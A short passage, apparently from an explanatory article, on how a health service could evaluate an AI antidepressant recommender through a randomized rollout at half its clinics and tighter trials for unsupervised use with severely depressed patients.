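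A service could avoid most of this trade-off by introducing the recommender at half its clinics, chosen at random. Patients at those clinics would get any benefit immediately, and comparing them with patients at the other clinics would show whether there was one. This would be reasonable for a tool that has passed the earlier tests and helps doctors choose among standard antidepressants. A tool that advises severely depressed patients without a clinician should first go through a smaller, closely supervised trial. The FDA's advisers were likewise more comfortable with an AI therapist for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression.
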